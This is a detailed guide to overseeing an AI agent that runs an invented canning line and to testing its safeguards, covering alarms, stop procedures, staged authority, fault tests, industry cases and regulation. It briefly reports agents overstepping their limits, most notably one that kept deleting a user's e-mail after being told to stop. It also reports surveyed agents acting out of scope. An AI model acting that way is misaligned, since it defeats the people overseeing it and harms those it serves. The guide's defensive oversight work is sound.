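An approval request that reads only "Release order: 50,000 cans" is hard to judge because it doesn't show what the command will do. A better display would read "Release order: 50,000 cans. Unshipped stock: 100,000. Confirmed customer orders: 60,000. Cannot be undone once filling starts." The operator could then see that stock already exceeds orders and that the release is probably unnecessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that requests show whether the user can reverse the action. The stock figure has to come from a pallet count or the filler's photocell, not from the agent.

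### What an alarm must show, and how often

An alarm signals a problem that needs an operator to act. For each alarm, HSE says the display should make clear what the condition is, which part of the plant it affects, what action to take, how urgent it is, when it began and whether it is still active. "Anomaly score high" gives almost none of this information. A usable alarm for the canning line would read: "10:14, high priority, active. Filler: 12,000 cans filled, 600 recognised. Stop the line and call the shift lead."

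The American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the guide EEMUA 191 set the accepted limits on alarm rates. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them.

| Measure for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10, or up to 20 at a stretch | More than 20 |
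| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The target of one alarm every ten minutes comes from an estimate that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these limits rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the publications, so they are a starting point rather than a measured limit of human ability. They also assume a large plant with a central control room. EEMUA issued the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), after the IChemE Safety Centre compiled its table, so a plant should check its targets against the new edition.

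One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 48 in an eight-hour shift. Approval requests take up the same operator's attention, so they should count towards that total. Approving 24 commands per shift would use up half of the 48. Approving all 480 commands would mean ten requests every ten minutes, which is within the limits only as a brief peak.

A runaway can cause an alarm flood by itself. If the inspection system failed to recognise 95% of the cans and raised an alarm for each, the alarm would sound 1,140 times a minute. The control software should sound one alarm and record the rest. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, which did not involve AI.

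### When an operator's response counts as a safeguard

Companies disagree about how much to rely on an operator. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some give alarms no credit in their risk calculations, while others assume that an alarm and its operator cut the risk by a factor of 100.

Bridges and colleagues allow an operator's response to be assigned a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation if it meets four conditions. The operator must have at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. Written instructions must state when and how to respond. One person must be able to carry out the response alone, and the operator must be able to see whether it has worked. Bridges and colleagues also want the time allowed for the response to be no more than half the process safety time.

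Suppose the level gauge on a tank sticks during filling, and a separate alarm sounds one minute later because the flow and the level no longer match. The operator takes five minutes to decide what to do and eight to reach the valve and close it, closing it 14 minutes after the gauge sticks. If the tank has room for another 200 cubic metres and fills at 5 cubic metres a minute, it overflows after 40 minutes. The operator may use half that time, or 20 minutes, so the response counts as a safeguard. If the tank has room for only 50 cubic metres, it overflows after 10 minutes and the limit is 5. The operator's response is then too slow, and the plant needs an automatic trip.

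Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for a decision when the alarm is clear and the process simple, and ten when the operator has to work out the cause. If the fault is new to everyone, they give the response no credit. This would seem to rule out a human check on unfamiliar products, where the difficulty is working out what has happened, unless the operator can stop the line before diagnosing the fault. For example, an operator who sees that the filler's count and the inspection count disagree can stop the line without knowing why. The written response can be the same every time, as HSE recommends for safety alarms.

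### Early signs of a runaway

Four signals would reveal most runaways on the canning line. The line has two loops, one in which a single order runs until the inspection system has recognised 100,000 cans, and one in which orders for 50,000 cans are repeated. The signals differ in how quickly they respond to these loops.

| Signal | Single endless order | Repeated orders | What could hide the runaway |
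|---|---|---|---|
| Reject rate | Within a minute | Within a minute | A lost connection to the inspection system |
| Filler's count against the order | After 83 minutes | Never, because each order ends normally | An agent that increases the order |
| Empty cans used against cans recognised | Within ten minutes | Within ten minutes | Taking both figures from the same database |
| Same command again, with no change in the reading it should affect | Never, because there is only one order | At the second order | Small changes in the wording or size of the command |

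The reject rate is the fastest signal, and it can also stop the line automatically. Comparing materials used with product accepted is nearly as fast. On a normal day, the line uses about 1.01 empty cans for each can the inspection system accepts. If the system recognises only 5% of cans, the line uses 20 for each one accepted. An alarm set at 1.05, calculated over ten minutes of production, would almost never sound on a healthy line.

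To catch repeated orders, the plant should compare output with confirmed customer orders as well as with the agent's orders. A healthy line may need the same order every day, so the warning sign is an order that repeats after the previous one left recognised stock unchanged. The software should treat nearly identical orders, such as 50,000 and 49,500 cans of the same product, as the same command. A run of refused commands should also trigger an alarm, because it means the agent is still trying to do something the limits forbid.

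Some runaways develop too slowly to trigger any of these alarms. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, quoted on the blog Future Humanism, recommends that people supervise patterns over time instead of checking each output. The blog's example is a refund approval rate that rises by 3% in a month. On the canning line, the half-hourly review could compare current figures with last month's for the same product.

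### Stopping the agent and restarting the line

The order of the steps matters, because some of them can make a runaway worse if the agent is still connected.

1. Stop the motion or flow. On the canning line, the operator cuts off the supply of empty cans and lets the filler finish those inside it. Anyone in danger justifies the emergency stop. On a reactor, this step closes the feed and leaves the cooling and stirring on.
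2. Withdraw the agent's write access at the control software, by disabling its login. Telling the agent to stop is not enough. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her e-mail despite an instruction to confirm first, and carried on when she told it to stop. Staff also have to disable the schedule that starts new sessions and any other agents that can send the same commands.
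3. Cancel queued orders, including purchases of metal and labels. Cancelling them while the agent still had access would only prompt it to order the cans again.
4. Hold everything made since the last moment when independent counts agreed. The cans may be sound, so nobody should scrap them yet, but they may also be defective, so nobody should ship them.
5. Preserve the logs before anyone restarts or reloads anything. They should include accepted and refused commands, sensor readings, images of rejected cans, the model's version and settings, and the agent's notes. The main record of what the agent did is the control software's log, not the agent's own account.
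6. Move to manual or fixed-logic control, after checking every setpoint that the agent could have changed. In a process that can't stop, this comes straight after withdrawing access.
7. Find the cause by following the reading back to a measurement that no agent produces. Knight Capital's staff guessed at the cause and made the fault worse.
8. Restart only under conditions that the plant wrote down beforehand.

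For the canning line, those conditions might be that engineers can reproduce the fault and show that the correction removes it, that no old orders remain in the queue, and that the filler's count matches the inspection count over a trial run of 1,000 cans. When the agent returns to service, it should at first only recommend orders, with a person releasing them. Clearing the alarm should not restore the agent's access, in line with HSE's advice that protective trips should not normally reset themselves.

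Many organisations can't yet do this quickly. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that a research firm ran for the security vendor Cequence. Only 32.2% said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours. About 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. The survey covers companies in general, not factories, but four hours on the canning line is 288,000 cans. Many organisations had also left credentials and access in place after ending an agent trial, so a plant may need to disable agents it thinks it has already retired.

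### Authority, drills and manual skill

Anyone on the line should be able to stop it without asking permission, and managers should not penalise a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The operator on shift also needs to be able to disable the agent's login. If that takes a call to IT or the supplier, the response involves several people and no longer meets Bridges and colleagues' conditions for simple credit. According to Future Humanism, John Bruggeman, a security officer at the technology provider CBTS, told CNBC that several people should know where an agent's "kill switch" is.

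Fewer people should have the authority to restart than to stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent's work be reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it. By that rule, a production manager with a monthly output target shouldn't decide whether the agent is ready to return.

Drills show whether operators respond to alarms fast enough. Bridges and colleagues describe one used at chemical plants, in which a supervisor hands a randomly chosen operator a card naming an alarm and times the response. Each drill takes 10 to 15 minutes. In 98 drills covering 12 responses at three companies, average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. The drills began with the card, so they didn't measure whether an operator would notice the alarm. A plant can test that separately by mixing known errors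 in with the agent's requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests, provided the control software blocks any that someone approves.

Practice also affects the failure rate. For a response that an operator practises *n* times a year, counting real alarms, the formula that Bridges and colleagues' firm uses is approximately:

failure probability = 0.0008 × (250 / n)^0.6 × multipliers for working conditions

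Bridges and colleagues treat slight fatigue (a multiplier of 2) and the lack of a standard for spoken instructions (a multiplier of 3) as normal in the process industries. With both multipliers, practising once a year gives a failure probability of 0.13, which is too high to count as a safeguard. Practising twice a year lowers it to 0.087, which is just good enough. The formula depends heavily on judgement, and they consider drills better evidence.

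Manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the line by hand. That skill fades when an agent does the job every day, and the people who trained before the agent arrived eventually leave. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. On the canning line, each crew could run one shift a month by hand with the agent in shadow mode, including a label change, when they are most likely to need to take over. The line may run a little less efficiently on those shifts, and the plant should count that loss as part of the agent's cost.

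## Testing the safeguards and widening the agent's authority

A plant can widen an agent's authority in stages, starting with recorded data, where a mistake can't affect production. This table lists six stages for the invented canning line, with suggested numbers.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's commands | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | Software logs them while the agent reads old data | No wrong response to any of the past year's label changes or sensor faults |
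| Simulation | A simulated line carries them out | Every deliberate runaway ends within its calculated limit |
| Shadow mode | Software logs them while the agent reads live data | 20 label changes, with an explanation for every difference between the agent's commands and the operators' |
| Advice | Operators enter the ones they agree with | 20 more label changes, and operators refuse the bad advice that engineers mix in |
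| Supervised control | The line carries them out within tight limits while someone watches | 20 more label changes in which no limit has to stop the agent, and a successful stop drill by every crew |
| Unattended control | The line carries them out and people review the trends | Permission that a person renews every shift |

Counting label changes is better than counting weeks, because a month without a new label tests very little. With 50 label changes a year, shadow mode, advice and supervised control would take about 14 months in total. A factory that makes a thousand products a year could finish all three stages in about three weeks.

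Simulation is the easiest stage to skip, but it is the only early stage that can expose the reordering loop, in which the agent orders another 50,000 cans because recognised stock has not risen. In shadow mode, the first 50,000 cans are never made, so repeating the order is correct and an engineer reading the log would find nothing wrong. The fault appears only if a simulated line makes the cans and the simulated inspection system fails to recognise them.

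Some events should reduce the agent's authority. When the line switches to a new label, the agent should return to supervised control for the first run if the label was prepared in advance, and should only give advice if it wasn't. After someone replaces a camera, lamp or sensor, the agent should stay in shadow mode until the independent counts agree. After a change to the model version or the prompt, engineers should restart testing from replayed data. If a limit or interlock stops the agent, or the agent's report contradicts the control software's log, the agent should go back to shadow mode until engineers find the cause.

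### A scheme with four levels

The PLC-programming assistant that Kersting and Benndorf built has four levels of access, which a plant could adapt for production orders.

| Level | PLC assistant | Agent on the canning line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers questions in text | Suggests why rejects have risen |
| 2 | Writes code on request | Drafts an order that stays in the chat window |
| 3 | Compiles the code when the engineer triggers it | Submits the draft to the command validator when a planner triggers it |
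| 4 | Loads the program when the engineer confirms | Releases the order when the planner confirms |

A person starts each step, so the agent can't turn its own draft into a released order.

In Kersting and Benndorf's example, the engineer loads the program and chooses to delete the controller's latches, values it normally keeps through a restart. If a plant stored the agent's cumulative totals in latches, deleting them would reset the totals to zero and give the agent a new allowance. Engineers should therefore store the totals where loading a program can't erase them.

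The scheme controls who starts an action but has no rule for how much testing should come first. In the example, the engineer goes straight from a successful compilation to the running plant.

### PLCWorld

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs that pass a basic check go wrong in a simulated plant. They gave six language models 100 control tasks, such as picking up a part or coordinating two jobs that share a shuttle. Each model wrote three programs per task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback. The simulated sensors responded to what the program did. The tasks and their operating conditions made 473 combinations.

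The basic check covered the program's structure and its use of inputs and outputs. Easy tasks involved one function, medium tasks linked several functions of one job, and hard tasks involved independent jobs that shared equipment.

| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Runs that broke a safety rule | Failed or broke a rule after passing the basic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
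| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 15% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 21% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% | 26% | 88% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate, 63%. Its programs passed the basic check in 1,393 of 1,419 cases, but in 520 of those they failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in 758 runs but broke a safety rule in 71 of them.

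Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than the wait to close, the lift rises without the part. A test under one set of conditions could easily miss this fault, because the program works whenever the gripper closes in time.

More checking of the code did not reliably raise success rates. Kim and colleagues adapted four systems that use compilers, formal verification or repeated revision, all with GPT-5.5. Their success rates ranged from 53% to 63%, against 61% for a comparable set of single attempts.

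One of these systems wrote a program to place a part on a receiver, along with the properties that a formal checker would test. A sensor signaled when the receiver had the part, but the system took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready for it. The program therefore waited for the signal before releasing the part, but the signal could not come until the part was released. The program passed the formal check because the properties contained the same mistake. The checks on Penkov and colleagues' mirror machine missed the swapped valve labels for a similar reason.

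The models wrote programs rather than controlling the simulated plant directly, so the failure rates don't transfer to an agent that issues orders. Kim and colleagues also had not compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment or tested the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the results give a plant good reason to add a simulated run under several conditions between the third and fourth levels of Kersting and Benndorf's scheme.

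### Fault tests

Engineers should run fault tests in simulation first and then repeat the harmless ones on the real line.

| Test | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| New label | Show sound cans with a design that the model has no examples of | The agent holds and asks a person |
| Defect on a new label | Smear the ink on some of those cans | The system still stops the smeared cans after someone approves the clean ones |
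| New variant | Put a familiar design on a narrower can | The agent holds and asks a person |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last reading while the process moves | An independent measurement raises an alarm and the agent stops using the reading |
| Missing reading | Unplug the sensor | The agent holds and does not treat the gap as zero |
| Contradictory readings | Send a count of 12,000 from the photocell and 600 from the inspection system | The line stops and the screen shows both figures |
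| Lost network | Cut the connection after the line accepts an order but before the confirmation arrives | The line makes the order once |

A frozen sensor is hardest to notice when it stops at an ordinary value, so engineers should freeze it at several normal values. The test also has to last longer than one cycle of the agent's slowest loop. If the agent plans once an hour, a ten-minute network failure will probably end before the agent orders again.

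Language models can help engineers extend the list. *Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) argues that a useful factory agent helps engineers discover before installation what could go wrong, but does not approve the automation.

The tests also need testing. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs to confirm that their evaluator would catch each kind of error, and it did. A plant can similarly identify useless fault tests by running them on an agent that ignores every alarm and seeing which ones the agent passes.

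### A deliberate runaway

An agent that works properly may never trigger a safeguard, so engineers should test the safeguards by temporarily replacing the agent with a short program that sends the commands a runaway agent would send. They then turn off all the waste limits except one and see whether that one stops the line. The interlocks that protect people stay on throughout and have their own schedule of proof tests.

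| Commands from the test program | Only waste safeguard left on | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fill an order for 100,000 with 5% of cans recognised | Photocell cap at 105% of the order | The line is at rest by about 107,400 cans |
| The same | Limit of 50 rejects in any 1,000 cans | The stop signal comes within a few seconds |
| The same | Alarm and operator | The operator stops the line before it has filled 100,000 cans |
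| Repeat an order for 50,000 | Limit of 75,000 unshipped cans | The software refuses the second order |
| The same | Waste stop on its own PLC | The filler loses its run signal at the permitted quantity |

The test orders can be smaller than those in a real runaway. With an order for 10,000 cans, the photocell cap triggers at 10,500 and the line makes another 2,400 before it stops. If the plant had to scrap all 2,900 surplus cans, the test would cost $725.

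Testing safeguards one at a time also takes fewer trials than testing them together. If each of two safeguards stops 29 runaways out of 29, engineers can be 95% confident that each fails less than 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both would fail together less than 1% of the time. Showing that with both safeguards on would take 299 trials. The shortcut doesn't work if the safeguards share a sensor, because their failures are then related.

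### How many trials are enough

The arithmetic for protective functions also applies to an agent. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with a probability of only about 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰). After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

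A single failure raises the number of trials considerably.

| Failures in the test | Trials for a bound of 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Engineers should set the number of trials in advance, because an agent that can keep trying until it gets a good run will eventually pass. If they correct a fault during the test, the count of trials starts over.

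The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred photographs of one holiday label are close to a single trial, because the model will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. If the photographs show 20 labels, 15 times each, they should be counted as 20 trials. With no failures in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

An agent can have a low overall failure rate even if it often fails on new products. Suppose that 2% of production runs use a new label and the agent mishandles 30% of those, but makes no mistakes on known labels. Its overall failure rate is 0.6%, so a supplier could truthfully claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. In a test of 300 randomly chosen runs, only about six would have a new label, and the agent would have about a one-in-six chance of finishing without a failure. Testing it on ten thousand more runs with known labels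 would provide no information about how it handles new ones.

New labels therefore need their own test, which engineers can run on past label changes. For each of last year's 50 changes, they rebuild the inspection model using only data from before the change, then replay the first hours of production with the new label. If none of the 50 trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%. That bound applies only to designs like last year's, so it would not cover the first label printed in metallic ink.

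The bound helps a plant decide whether it has tested enough. With a failure rate of 14% and 50 label changes a year, the line would have seven runaways a year. If the photocell cap holds each loss to $11,850, they would cost about $83,000 a year. At 6%, the line would have three runaways, costing about $36,000. The plant can reduce either figure much further by preparing each label before the run.

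### Preparing a seasonal label

The marketing department knows about a holiday label months before the camera sees it. The plant's task is to get that information to every system that will need it, which did not always happen at Starbucks. A controlled change for the canning line could work like this:

1. Marketing registers the label with a product code, artwork, start and end dates, and the quantity it expects to sell. One named person is responsible for the change.
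2. The printer sends sample cans. Staff confirm that they are sound, photograph some of them under the line's own lamps and add the images to the inspection model's examples of normal.
3. Engineers run other sample cans through the inspection system. If it accepts 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it will reject fewer than 5% of such cans, which is the point at which the reject limit stops the line. They also run cans with smeared ink and crooked labels, which the system should still reject.
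4. Planners connect the new code to the stock figures that the agent uses.
5. A planner sets the permitted quantity for the season, with an end date after which the old limits return.
6. Engineers replay the change in simulation, with the agent reading the new code.
7. The manufacturing execution system refuses to release any order for the code until the responsible person has signed off the earlier steps.
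8. An operator supervises the first run and compares the filler's count with the inspection count after 1,000 cans, which takes less than a minute.

The fourth step is easy to forget because it doesn't involve the camera. Suppose the inspection system recognises every holiday can and records it under the holiday code, but the agent's stock target still uses the ordinary code. Recognised stock under the ordinary code stays at zero, so the agent orders another 50,000 cans in each planning cycle. The reject rate is normal, and an engineer looking for a vision fault finds none.

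Switching back to the ordinary label in January requires the same procedure. The model must still have its examples of the ordinary can, and it should now reject the holiday design, because a leftover holiday can would be the wrong product.

The plant can use a similar procedure for a new ink supplier, camera, model version or prompt. Some changes will come too quickly for this procedure, such as when a supplier runs out of cans and sends a different kind. The line can still run in those cases, with the agent limited to giving advice.

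### Yokogawa's control AI in Japan and Saudi Arabia

One of the longest public records of a learned model controlling a plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials (formerly part of JSR) makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa's agent controls two valves on a distillation column. Operators used to set these valves by hand because changes in the weather disrupted the conventional controls.

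The project began in August 2020 and went through most of the stages described above. According to Yokogawa (2022), the company trained the agent on a simulated plant, then used past operating data to check whether the agent was stable and how it responded to problems. With live data, the company also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators then entered the agent's valve settings by hand. In January 2022 the agent took direct control for 35 days, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response to a malfunction.

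The model has narrow authority. It works within 5% of the target liquid level, and staff can switch it off and return to conventional control.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the agent after almost a year of tests. The two companies reported that the agent used 40% less steam than manual control, maintained good product quality throughout, and had no problems even though outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The research firm IoT Analytics supported the claim that the adoption was a world first, but there seems to be no published outside evaluation of the agent's performance.

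Even taken at face value, the record supports only a modest claim about reliability. If problems occur at random, 35 days without one gives 95% confidence that they happen less often than about once every 12 days. A year without one would lower that limit to about three a year. The column also made the same product throughout, so the record provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

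In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with its later account, in which it reported that a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown, in April 2022. The old model may well have been usable, but the year of operation that followed is not evidence of this, because the new version was running by then.

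The later account also mentions that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the agent. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant had a way to stop the agent, but some operators apparently weren't sure they were allowed to use it.

The savings in steam, amine and power at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant are also company figures, announced by Yokogawa (2025). Trade coverage adds little independent support. Process Worldwide's *Yokogawa Deploys Multiple Autonomous Control AI Agents at Saudi Gas Plant*, for example, gives the company's press release as its source. The announcement does not report how often a limit or interlock had to stop the agents, so a buyer should ask.

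Suppliers are now selling this kind of control more widely. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a system for the plastics maker Borouge International. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its main control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Both sources are product announcements, so they show what plants can buy but not how well it works.

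### Legal duties in the EU and the US

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU's rules for AI in machinery by amending the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity |
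| August 2028 | Deadline for the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |

The AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery. The amendment moved machinery to a different list, so those requirements will instead apply to manufacturers through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must transfer to the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents.

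Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves protections for workers uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain why. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, says that until the Commission acts, manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, has been published and that the rest are still in development.

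Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A company that adds an agent to an existing machine can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties, because the regulation covers digital as well as physical modifications. This can happen if the manufacturer did not plan the modification, and it both creates a new hazard or increases a risk and calls for new protective measures.

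Most of these rules probably don't apply to an agent that only releases production orders, because surplus cans endanger nobody, but they may apply to one that sets a conveyor's speed. Much depends on the definition of a "safety component", which Ståhl and Romani fear the EU could narrow.

The United States seems to have no federal workplace-safety standard specifically for AI control agents, but the general rules apply whatever controls the machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Other federal rules require guards on dangerous machinery.

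Plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must also follow the process safety management standard. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, they must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has authorised it. Giving an agent control of a reactor's setpoints would almost certainly count as such a change.

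Under the lockout rule, technicians must isolate a machine's energy supply and lock it off before they reach in for maintenance. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation, so disabling the agent's login would not be enough to make the filler safe to work on.
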